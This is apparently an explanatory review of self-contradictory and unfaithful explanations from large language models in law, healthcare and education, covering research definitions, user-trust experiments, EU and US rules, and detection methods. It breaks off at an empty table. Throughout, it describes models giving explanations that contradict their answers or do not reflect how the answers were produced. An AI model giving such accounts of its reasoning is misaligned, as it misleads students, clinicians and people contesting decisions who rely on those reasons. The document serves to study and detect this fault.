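# Detecting self-contradictory explanations from large language models in law, healthcare and education

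## What is a self-contradictory explanation?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It can write an answer to a question and an explanation that gives reasons for the answer. An explanation is self-contradictory when it conflicts with the answer it accompanies, with another part of itself, or with the same model's answer to a related question. Such conflicts matter to people who use a model's explanations to check its answers, and researchers have been trying to define them and build tests for them since at least 2022.

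In an invented school example, a history question asks for two causes of a war, and the rubric gives one point for each. The model reads a student's answer, writes that the student named both causes, and awards 1 out of 2. Anyone who knows the rubric can see, without reading the answer, that the model's explanation contradicts its score.

### How an answer and an explanation come about

A model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, picks one and adds it to the text. Training makes "2 out of 2" a likely continuation of "the student named both causes", but does not guarantee it. No step in the procedure checks whether the mark contradicts the sentence before it and rejects the pair if it does.

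A model can write its answer and its reasons in either order. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, call these orders "predict-then-explain" and "explain-then-predict". When the answer comes first, it can shape the reasons that follow, known as a post-hoc explanation, but they cannot change it. When the reasons come first, as step-by-step reasoning known as a chain of thought, they become part of the text from which the model computes its answer, but this does not guarantee that the answer depends on them. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, note in their survey of earlier systems that a model which explains and predicts together may not use the explanation when it predicts.

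*Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri, 2026) documented such failures in logic problems where a program can check every line. The problems used operators such as AND and OR, along with others under invented names, and included a table defining each operator. The model had to apply an operator several times in a row. On chains of seven operations, Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model since superseded, got 31 of 450 problems wrong, and in all 31 every written step was correct. The researchers then used a program to check 34 errors from a second batch. In every one, the last step came out as "True" but the model answered "False". When they put the 31 faulty chains into new conversations and asked what value the last step had computed, the same model gave the right value every time. GPT-4o made no errors on chains of that length, so the result is weak evidence of how common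 the fault is across models. The fault is almost exactly the one in the grading example, except that here nobody can dispute what the steps imply.

In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, the models produced the conflict themselves. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) introduced it deliberately by taking worked solutions with correct steps and replacing only the final sentence with a wrong answer. When asked to answer from the altered text, models mostly repeated the wrong answer, even though they could solve many of the same problems from the steps alone.

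A model may also settle on an answer before it finishes writing the reasoning that leads up to it. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) took trial answers from five models partway through their chains of thought and found that between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the trial answer had first matched the final one. Some of that text may be real checking, and a model can abandon an answer and later return to it. Still, a good part of the reasoning written before an answer may be closer to a post-hoc explanation than its position suggests.

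Standard training does not directly enforce consistency across questions either. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the standard objectives, which train a model to give high probability to example outputs or to earn a high reward for its own outputs. Both objectives add up scores for individual input-output pairs, so no term compares the reply to one student's script with the reply to another's. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that consistency across questions may still emerge if the training data are broad enough.

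A trainer could directly reward agreement between the reasons and the answer within a single reply. An experiment in *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), on two small models that take both images and text, suggests that rewarding only correct answers does not produce this agreement. Accuracy rose by between 1 and 2.5 percentage points. On questions chosen to provoke bad replies, the share of replies containing a contradiction went from 13.0% to 13.8% in the smaller model and from 9.7% to 9.9% in the larger. With a small extra penalty for contradictions and three other faults, the share fell from its starting level to 11.0% in the smaller model but rose to 10.9% in the larger.

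### Three kinds of conflict

The grading example is a conflict between explanation and answer: the reasons lead to one mark and the model gives another.

Two steps of an explanation can also conflict with each other. Suppose the model writes that the student named both causes, says two sentences later that the second cause is missing, and awards 1 out of 2. The mark follows from the later statement, so a reader who compares only the last sentence with the mark will miss the contradiction. Wang and colleagues count a reply as contradictory when it makes two claims about one thing that cannot both be true in the same circumstances, and never settles which of them stands. The last condition matters for chains of thought, in which models often correct what they have written. For example, "One cause; no, the last paragraph has a second" is not contradictory, because it makes clear that the second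 claim replaces the first.

Contradictions of this sort have become rare in the strongest models but still occur. Wang and colleagues tested models on 2,415 image questions that they had selected for difficulty, and examined only the text that the user receives, not any separate reasoning channel. GPT-5.5 contradicted itself in 0.14% of replies when it reasoned first and in 0.75% when it answered directly. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 0.44% and 1.18%, respectively. These figures are rough because an LLM judge (a language model that assesses another model's output) labelled the replies, and human annotators agreed with only a little over half of its contradiction labels on a separate calibration set. Because the questions were selected for difficulty, the figures also don't show how often contradictions occur in ordinary use.

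Finding a conflict between a model's explanation and its answer to a related question requires asking both questions. *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard example. Asked whether sparrows can fly, a model explains that all birds can fly. Asked whether penguins can fly, it answers "no". If it also said "yes" for sparrows, both answers are true, and a test that scores only answers would give it full marks. However, its answers don't follow the rule it gave as its reason. A model used in a school contradicts itself in the same way when it tells one student that spelling does not count and then takes a point off another student for spelling.

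*Self-CTRL* (2026) requires that a model's description of its own behaviour predict what the model does when asked separately. The model produces the description and the behaviour each without seeing the other. Pres and colleagues define a more general function of two inputs and two outputs, which returns 0 if the outputs are related as the inputs require and −1 otherwise.

The hard part is choosing the relation. Few people would dispute that two scripts differing only in the student's name should get equal marks. For an explanation and a new case, somebody has to decide what the explanation commits the model to. "All birds can fly" plainly covers penguins, but many people would read "birds can fly" as allowing exceptions, and most of models' explanations contain no "all".

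### A definition by right and wrong steps

Liu, Sanyal and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection*, a paper they revised in 2024, gave a formal definition and tried it on short sentences in which a model has to say whom a pronoun refers to. They split the explanation into steps. For each step i they set rᵢ = 1 if the step is correct and rᵢ = 0 if it is wrong. They set a = 1 if the answer is correct and a = 0 if it is wrong. A response is self-contradictory if it meets at least one of these conditions:

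- Type 1: every rᵢ = 1, yet a = 0. Correct reasoning comes with a wrong answer.
- Type 2: at least one rᵢ = 0, yet a = 1. Wrong reasoning comes with a correct answer.
- Type 3: two different steps contradict each other.

Wrong reasoning with a wrong answer gets a label of its own, "WW", and does not count as self-contradictory.

Their example of Type 3 is a clear contradiction. Given the sentence "The cleaner got mad at the farmer because she brought lots of dirt", the model wrote that the farmer had brought the dirt, and then concluded that "she" was the cleaner. Their example of Type 2 is less clearly a contradiction. An analyst runs into an attendant who keeps raising "his" voice, and the model picks the attendant because "his" indicates a man. The reason is poor, since the analyst could be a man too, but the model offers it for the answer it gave, and nothing in the reply contradicts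 that answer.

The grading example shows where the trouble comes from. In the table the rubric stays the same and the script changes.

| What the student did | What the model writes | Mark given | Label under the definition of Liu and colleagues | Do the reasons support the mark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named both causes | "The student named both causes" | 1 of 2 | Type 1 | No |
| Named one cause | "The student named both causes" | 1 of 2 | Type 2 | No |
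| Named neither cause | "The student named both causes" | 1 of 2 | WW, not counted | No |
| Named both causes, the second at the very end | "The student named both causes in the opening line" | 2 of 2 | Type 2 | Yes |

In the first three rows, the model produces the same text with the same conflict, but the text receives three different labels, one of which excludes it from the count. In the last row, the argument runs smoothly from a false detail to a correct mark, but the definition counts it as self-contradictory.

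The uneven result has a logical reason. True statements cannot entail a false one, meaning that a false statement cannot follow necessarily from true ones. So when every step is correct and the answer is wrong, as in Type 1, the steps do fail to establish the answer. False statements can entail a true one without any fault in the logic, so Type 2 includes valid arguments as well as real conflicts. Excluding WW has the opposite effect, because it leaves out cases where a model gets the facts wrong and gives a wrong answer that doesn't follow from them. Type 3 recovers some of these cases, because Liu and colleagues treat the conclusion as part of the reasoning. If the model restates its mark as the last step of the explanation, an annotator can check that step against the others.

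Liu and colleagues sorted the Type 2 cases further and found that the most common fault was begging the question, in which the explanation assumes what it should prove. In one example, "The analyst walked to the cashier because she needed to make a deposit", the model reasoned that the analyst needed to make the deposit, so "she" was the analyst. For GPT-3.5, this fault made up between 62% and 80% of everything they counted as self-contradictory, depending on the test set. Yet a circular explanation agrees with its answer. When Liu and colleagues fed explanations back to a model and asked the original question again, circular reasoning led to the same answer as before, so the check did not flag it.

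The definition therefore mostly identifies bad reasoning that an accuracy score would hide. That is useful, but a rate computed from it is not a rate of contradiction. Types 1 and 2 also require someone who already knows the right answer and can mark every step, but people often look for contradictions in a legal or medical opinion because no answer key exists.

### Entailment, and support for the opposite answer

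A year earlier, Ye and Durrett had used a different definition. They call an explanation consistent if a human reader perceives it as entailing the model's answer, and factual if it fits the passage the model was given. When asked who was older, George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson, the model correctly gave their years of birth as 1835 and 1808, but answered Atzerodt. The explanation is factual but inconsistent, because those dates make Johnson older. When asked how many chapters a certain manga has, the model took the number 64 from a sentence about a different title, wrote that the manga has 64 chapters, and answered 64. That explanation is consistent but not factual.

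The last column of the table shows the results of applying this criterion. The first three rows fail and the last one passes, and a reader can tell this without seeing the script. However, the criterion has a weakness, because nearly every explanation leaves some premise unstated. For example, "The student named both causes" entails 2 out of 2 only together with the rubric. How much a reader may fill in is a matter of judgement, as Ye and Durrett concede by making a human's perception the standard.

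An explanation can also fail to entail an answer without contradicting it. "The essay is clearly organised" neither supports a score of 1 out of 2 nor contradicts it. Liu and colleagues' Type 1 includes similar gaps. In one example, the sentence gives a reason why a carpenter hired an assistant, but the model bases its wrong answer on the first clause and never mentions the reason. "Contradiction" is too strong a word for this. It is better to distinguish "unsupported" from "contradicted", as researchers do in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither.

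Entailment can also be too easy to achieve. A circular explanation entails its answer because it already assumes it. In classical logic, an explanation with two contradictory steps also entails its answer, because a contradiction entails every statement. Few human readers would judge it that way, but a test for entailment needs a separate check for conflicts between steps.

Zhao and Daumé start from the idea that an explanation should show why the model gave one answer and not another. They therefore require that it not support both an answer and its negation. Their example is the task of classifying hotel reviews as truthful or deceptive. GPT-4 justified each verdict on the same review by observing that the reviewer used a lot of positive language. Either explanation would have satisfied a reader who saw it alone, but the shared observation gives no reason to choose one verdict over the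 other. Zhao and Daumé turn this idea into a score, PEX, which measures how far an explanation favours the answer over its negation.

Some explanations fail this criterion but might pass under the other definitions. For example, "The student discusses the causes of the war" fails because it fits 1 out of 2 and 2 out of 2 equally well, although it is neither false nor in conflict with the mark. The criterion works best for questions with two possible verdicts. The negation of "1 out of 2" covers both 0 and 2, and an explanation may rule out only one of them. "The student named at least one cause" rules out 0 but leaves 2 open.

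The response in the original grading example is faulty by all of these criteria. Explanations that are circular, vague, incomplete or built on a false premise are faulty by some criteria but not others, so two studies of the same model can report very different rates of "inconsistency" without either making a mistake.

### Consistency, correctness, plausibility, faithfulness and instability

Consistency, the absence of such conflicts, does not show that an answer is true. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, compares how two models of different sizes answered one exam question. Both wrote fluent, confident explanations of the same length and form, but they differed on a single anatomical fact that decided the answer. The model that had the fact wrong reasoned correctly from it to the wrong conclusion, which the study describes as typical of incorrect answers among the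 models it tested. A search for contradictions would miss every error of this type.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader. It overlaps with consistency, since readers tend to distrust an explanation that visibly fails to support its answer, and Ye and Durrett say that their notion of consistency resembles plausibility. But an inconsistent explanation can still seem plausible if the reader can't see the conflict, as with the hotel-review explanations, each of which is plausible until it is read alongside the other.

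Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the answer. Suppose a model bases its marks on the length of a script. It gives a short script 1 out of 2 and writes that the student named only one cause. The explanation supports the mark and may be true of the script, but it doesn't describe how the model arrived at the mark. Zhao and Daumé therefore treat consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not as proof of it. Whether it is necessary is open to question, because Rao and colleagues call their correct reasoning chains faithful although the declared answers contradict them.

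A model is unstable if it gives different answers to the same question. For example, it might give a student's answer 1 out of 2 on Monday because the answer names one cause, and give the same answer 2 out of 2 on Tuesday because it names two. Each reply is consistent on its own. Instability can also look like a contradiction. If a model states that all birds can fly but answers "no" when asked whether penguins can, the two statements conflict. But if it answers "no" only half the time, the conflict may be due more to chance than to the explanation, and checking this requires repeating the penguin question.

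Rao and colleagues reran their seven-step problems at three settings of temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into picking each token. The number of replies with a correct chain of reasoning and a wrong answer hardly changed, at 57, 53 and 51 out of 900. But of the 31 problems that had first shown this conflict, only 46% showed it again at the lowest temperature. The researchers conclude that the fault is structural. The steady overall rate supports that conclusion, but the results for individual problems support it less well, and a tester who reran one problem after a faulty reply might easily find the fault gone.

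The term "self-contradiction" is also used for conflicts that involve no explanation. *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023) examines pairs of factual sentences that one model writes in the same context and that cannot both be true. In one example, a model asked to describe the computer scientist William T. Freeman wrote that he was born on August 15, 1955. The researchers gave the model the preceding text again, reduced its sentence to "He; was born; _", and had it write a new sentence to fill the gap. It wrote 1960. The second date came from the test, so no user received a text containing both. With this method, the researchers found contradictions for 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences.

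Neither date is a reason for the other, so the pair doesn't show whether the model's reasons support its answers. It does show, without an encyclopedia, that at least one of the sentences is false. This is useful when outside sources are not enough, as with the 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions that online text could not settle. But the contradiction doesn't show which sentence to discard, and human annotators judged both sentences to be wrong in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictory pairs. Likewise, a teacher who notices that "both causes" conflicts with a mark of 1 out of 2 should not assume that changing the mark to 2 will correct the error.

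## Why do contradictions matter in law, healthcare and education?

The student in the grading example has more at stake than the teacher. She wants to learn from the explanation and may want to use it to appeal her mark. Clinicians and people in legal disputes also read explanations to act on them, and a contradiction can make that harder even when the model's answer is right.

### What people use explanations for

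Suppose the student named only one cause of the war, and the model correctly gives her 1 out of 2 but writes that she named both. Anyone who checks the mark against the rubric will find no mistake. But the explanation misleads the student into thinking her second point was a cause, and she may well repeat it in the exam. If she appeals, the school has to defend a correct mark that its own software's explanation contradicts.

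The student at least has a chance of noticing the conflict. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), which evaluated feedback that language models wrote on statistics exams, distinguishes two kinds of error. Students can easily identify some errors, which mainly frustrate or distract them. Others are convincing but wrong explanations, which "silently" teach a false concept. If the model had written "both causes" and awarded 2 out of 2, nothing in the reply would have made the student suspicious.

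Clinicians use a model's explanation to check its recommendation before acting on it. In a hypothetical case, a patient with poor kidney function needs an antibiotic that the kidneys clear. The model correctly recommends a reduced dose but explains that the patient's kidney function is normal. The doctor can't tell whether the model misread the blood test or only described it wrongly, so she has to work out the dose herself from the patient's record. A doctor in a hurry who believed the explanation might prescribe the full dose.

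In law, people need reasons to contest a decision. In one case, which involved automated credit scoring but no language model, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The customer, known in the court papers as CK, had failed an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal blog post on the case. The refusal may still have been correct, but to challenge it, CK had to know whether to dispute the data about her, the way the agency had weighed them, or the operator's use of the result. She could not work this out from a good score and a refusal for bad credit.

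The doctor can check the explanation against the patient's record, but CK could not see the calculation behind her score, and a student may not know the rubric well enough to spot a conflict. The harm a contradiction does therefore depends partly on whether the reader notices it and what the reader does next.

### How readers react to explanations and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 308 adults in the United States. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right. Each question came with a prepared reply from a fictitious model called Theta. The reply was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with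 or without links to sources, and every participant saw each of the eight combinations once. Participants did not find out during the task whether Theta was right. The table shows how often they gave the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's answer | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

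Explanations made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. Agreement with wrong answers is high in the first column because the wrong answers to the chosen questions tended to look more plausible. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65% of participants wanted to ask one after an answer without an explanation, but only 28% did after an answer with an explanation.

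Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America. Participants still accepted the wrong answer in 69.7% of cases when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it did not and about 73% when there was no explanation. A visible contradiction thus roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of having an explanation. Some of the difference may come from the questions themselves, because only three had contradictory explanations and Kim and colleagues had not planned which ones would.

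*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) removed that weakness in a follow-up that used the same questions with 604 new participants. Every reply now included an explanation, and the researchers separately varied whether the answer was right and whether the explanation was consistent. One inconsistent reply stated that people could dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, but also that the authorities had banned diving there. Participants agreed with 85% of consistent replies and 62% of inconsistent ones. Whether the answer was right had no reliable effect on agreement.

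People in this experiment detected contradictions far better than false answers, and they treated contradictions as a warning. The warning was only somewhat useful, because half of the contradictory replies gave the right answer and participants probably rejected some of those. If developers train a model to write smoother explanations without making its answers more accurate, they remove one of the few signs of trouble that ordinary readers respond to.

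Both experiments used short replies on general knowledge. Kim and colleagues expected that most people could see the contradictions, and they warn that the effect may disappear in long or specialised text. The layout of an explanation also seems to matter. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people step-by-step solutions by GPT-5, some of which contained a single planted error, such as a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. Participants preferred solutions laid out as a plan or as a series of smaller problems, but they were better at finding errors in a plain chain of thought. With the formats they preferred, they more often flagged correct solutions as wrong, and they trusted the solutions highly but were not very willing to check them.

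### Do professionals and better explanations change the picture?

Expertise helps doctors reject a model's wrong answers, but they do so less often when a cited source appears to support the answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer questions alone and then again after seeing a model's answer with its cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians also judged whether each source supported the model's answer. When their first answer was right and the model's was wrong, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if they found no supporting source, but in only 8 of 23 if they found one.

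The numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged which answers were well supported, so the wrong answers in that group may simply have been harder to reject. Even so, the pattern fits the experiments with lay readers. Most of the physicians abandoned a correct decision when the answer they saw appeared to have support, but they were more wary when it visibly lacked support. Written explanations can have a similar effect. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on medical second opinions from language models, cites an earlier study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained substantial errors.

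In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people with a high-school education university-entrance problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that they were unlikely to be able to solve. Half of the model's answers were wrong, and each group of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided post-hoc explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support a milder claim, since people accepted 61% of right answers with no explanation and 75% with a one-sided one, but their acceptance of wrong answers rose only from about 53% to about 58%. When the explanation argued both for and against the answer, people accepted about 47% of wrong answers. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of this size could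 easily be chance.

Explanations clearly help in some settings. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with 20 people per group and a model that was right 60% of the time. Participants who saw only the model's answers agreed with 62.5% of the right ones and corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw the model's explanations agreed with 89.2% and corrected 47.5%. But on visual puzzles, explanations made people more confident without making them more accurate.

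One possible reason is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument. If so, explanations are most useful when readers have something to check them against. A lawyer with the statute open or a doctor with the patient's record does, but a student still learning the subject or someone who receives a refusal letter often doesn't.

### What the law requires

Laws give some people a right to an explanation and require some organisations to make software understandable. The most relevant rules are the EU's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on software that advises clinicians.

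| Provision | What it covers | Who receives the information | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | High-risk systems, meaning those with a use on the list in Annex III and those in certain regulated products, including many medical devices | The organisation that uses the system | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for products |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rest on the output of an Annex III system, except critical infrastructure | The person affected | See below |
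| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated decisions about a person that have legal or similarly significant effects | The person affected | Since May 2018 |
| FDA guidance on clinical decision support | Software that gives recommendations to health professionals | The health professional | Current version issued January 2026 |

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the AI Act, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). National Law Review reports that it delayed the obligations for Annex III systems, including those in Article 13, from August 2026 to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, but the right it creates depends on a system being high-risk under Annex III, so few people are likely to get much use from it before December 2027.

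Annex III covers many AI systems used in education, including those that decide on admissions, evaluate learning outcomes or monitor tests for cheating. It would normally cover an automatic marker. In law, it covers systems intended to help courts research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, but not a chatbot that a litigant consults at home. In healthcare, it includes systems that decide who is eligible for public health services, set health insurance prices or sort emergency patients by urgency. Diagnostic software usually qualifies as high-risk as a medical device instead, in which case Article 13 applies but Article 86 does not.

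Article 13 requires the developer to make a system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The developer must also supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy and limits and, where applicable, any features that help explain an output. A model's own explanation could be one of those features, but it can't replace the instructions. Article 86 requires the organisation that made the decision to give the affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the AI system played and of the main elements of the decision. A school might pass on the model's text to cover the main elements, but it would still have to explain the model's part, for instance whether a teacher reviewed the mark. A student given 1 out of 2 with the explanation "named both causes" would have a good argument that the explanation was neither clear nor meaningful.

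Neither article requires anyone to test explanations for consistency. Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest, requiring high-risk systems to maintain consistent accuracy and robustness and to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies. It doesn't mention explanations, but a regulator could read it as covering explanations that conflict with answers.

The GDPR also touches on what produced a decision. Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, and gives people the right to contest those it permits on the basis of a contract or consent. The article can still apply when a human signs off on the decision. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender or seller "draws strongly" on it. Article 15 entitles the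 person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The Court of Justice settled what that phrase requires in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), ruling that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data to reach the result. Providing a complex formula would not be enough. The explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). If the company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must submit that information to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

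The company must describe what it "actually applied", so its explanation must be faithful. A language model's explanation of its own answer is not guaranteed to be, and a company that passed one on without checking it would be taking a risk. The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company can check such a counterfactual by changing the data and running the system again, but the judgment does not require it to do so and sets no standard of consistency.

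In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets this exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it. The guidance does not extend the exclusion to tools for patients.

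According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by disclosing the intended use, the patients concerned, the required inputs, and a plain-language account of how they developed and validated the algorithm. A model's explanation of one recommendation doesn't contain most of this. It could help a clinician see which facts about the patient support the recommendation, but if it contradicts the recommendation, the clinician has no usable basis to review. The FDA also considers how urgent the decision is, since a clinician with no time to read the reasons can't review them. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not defined which decisions are "time-critical" and that the guidance does not address AI.

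The guidance doesn't require a consistency test either. This omission matters more than it does in the EU rules, because the FDA doesn't regulate software as a device if it meets all four conditions. The law then relies on clinicians to catch mistakes by reading the basis for the recommendation. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues could do this, but they still often gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one.

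### Do human explanations deserve more trust?

Human professionals also give reasons that had little to do with their decisions. A judge may sense which side should win and then look for precedents, and an experienced doctor may recognise an illness before she can say how. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. These were ordinary shoppers, but professional training probably doesn't remove the tendency altogether.

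Human explanations are not always more useful to readers than a model's. In the LSAT experiment, participants who read explanations written by experts corrected 36.2% of the model's wrong answers, while those who read the model's own explanations corrected 47.5%. On this view, institutions should judge a model by its results, as they might judge a surgeon, and should not refuse a tool that helps patients just because its explanations are poor.

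The argument for putting accuracy ahead of consistent explanations is strongest in medicine, where later tests and the patient's recovery often show who was right. A large, proven gain in accuracy should count for more than an occasional muddled explanation. But accuracy is an average over many patients, and a doctor has to decide about one. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers with the model's help but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. They could not have used an overall accuracy figure to tell which changes were mistakes, but explanations that reliably matched the model's answers might have helped.

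In law, often no later event shows whether a decision was correct. Lawyers argue about whether a judge applied the right rule to the right facts by examining the judge's reasons, so an accuracy score would depend on someone's assessment of those reasons. In teaching, the explanation is part of the result, because a student who gets the right mark but learns a false rule has been taught badly.

Institutions already check the reasons people give. Opposing lawyers cross-examine witnesses, appeal courts can overturn a judgment whose reasons don't support it, and exam boards have a second person mark the same script. These checks exist partly because people rationalise, so the comparison with humans is a reason to check models' explanations too. One useful check is much easier to carry out on a model. A tester can change one fact in a case and put it to the model in a new conversation, with no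 trace of its first answer, whereas a judge would remember the original case.

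## Can a contradiction be found by reading one response?

The simplest way to look for a contradiction is to read the question, the explanation and the answer, and decide whether the explanation supports the answer, contradicts it or does neither. This requires no second conversation or altered case. Researchers have used people, small classifiers and other language models to make this judgment.

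### How the test works

In the grading example, a tester splits the reply into the explanation, "The student named both causes", and the mark, rewritten as "The student earns 1 out of 2". The reader then asks what follows if the explanation is true. Under a rubric with one point per cause, the student must earn 2, so the label is "contradicts". An explanation that the student named one cause would get "supports", and one that praised the essay's organisation would get "unclear".

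The reader needs the rubric, because without it they can't rule out that full marks required dates as well as causes. It is better to leave out the student's script, because a reader who sees that she named only one cause may approve the mark as correct without checking the explanation. The tester should also delete any sentence in the explanation that states the mark. If the explanation ends with "so this earns 1 out of 2", a hurried reader can match that number to the mark given without weighing the reasons.

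An entailment classifier is a model trained on pairs of sentences that people have labelled by whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In one pair from a dataset that Ye and Durrett used, the first sentence describes a woman in a wheelchair following a toddler, and the second is "A toddler is walking near his wheelchair bound grandmother". The label is "neither" because the woman may not be his grandmother. Classifiers take little compute to run on thousands of replies, but a rubric followed by a long explanation looks very different from such a pair.

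An LLM judge can be given the rubric in its prompt. In *SMARTER*, Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) used an LLM judge outside the three fields. They trained small models to label social media posts as, for example, hateful, offensive or normal, and to explain the label. GPT-4o-mini, the judge, judged that the explanation entailed the label in more than 96% of cases and contradicted it in 0.4% to 3.6%, depending on the model and dataset. It then compared the explanations that had passed with the written definition of the label, which serves as a rubric, and found contradictions in another 0.9% to 3.6%.

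One of the researchers independently labelled 150 random pairs and agreed almost perfectly with the judge, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But at the rates the judge reported, only about three of those pairs would be contradictions, so the score depends on a few cases. In the study by Wang and colleagues, human annotators disputed many of the judge's contradiction labels. A validation sample for a judge should therefore include plenty of contradictions, even if the tester has to search for them.

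### What annotators found in early models

Liu and colleagues used human readers for their main results. They took 50 sentences from each of three sets of pronoun puzzles and gave them to GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus, all long since superseded. Each model answered with and without six worked examples in the prompt, and with the answer before or after the reasons, for a total of 1,800 responses. The table shows the share of responses that met their definition of self-contradictory reasoning, which includes bad reasoning as well as real conflicts. Each percentage covers 50 responses, so one response changes it by 2 points.

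| Model | Worked examples | WinoBias (answer first / reasons first) | WinoGender (answer first / reasons first) | WinoGrande (answer first / reasons first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | 28% / 34% | 60% / 40% | 30% / 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | Six | 32% / 38% | 26% / 22% | 18% / 20% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 48% / 46% | 42% / 26% | 24% / 30% |
| Mistral 7B | Six | 50% / 44% | 26% / 32% | 26% / 30% |
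| Claude 3 Opus | None | 10% / 64% | 12% / 20% | 6% / 6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Six | 10% / 8% | 2% / 6% | 4% / 4% |

Claude 3 Opus did best almost everywhere, but 64% of its WinoBias responses had a faulty or contradictory explanation. It got 90% of the answers right, so at least 54% of its responses combined a right answer with such an explanation. Across all the models, higher accuracy went with fewer faults (a correlation of −0.63), but there was no reliable link for GPT-3.5 alone.

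Liu and colleagues then annotated a larger set of 2,126 responses from GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B and sorted the faults by type. Some explanations contained nothing false but used only part of the sentence ("evidence missing"), or covered all of it without connecting it to the answer ("incomplete reasoning"). Others were based on a shortcut, such as choosing the farmer because the pronoun is "she" ("questionable cause"), contained misinterpretations of the sentence ("wrong context knowledge"), or were circular. Contradictory steps were rare in GPT-3.5's explanations. On WinoBias, they accounted for 1 of its 325 counted cases, compared with about 35 of 276 for Mistral 7B.

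Worked examples changed the kind of fault in the reasoning. In one comparison where the reasons came before the answer, shortcuts fell from 83% to 20% of the cases in which faulty reasoning led to a right answer, while circular explanations rose from 0% to 70%.

Ye and Durrett had asked more narrowly whether the explanation entails the answer. For one test, they generated short passages about who knows whom. For example, the explanation "Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle" entails the answer "Mary" to the question "Who hangs out with a student?" Every explanation should have this form, so a simple program could check them. The table shows how often the explanation entailed the answer in 250 questions.

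| Model | Answer first | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
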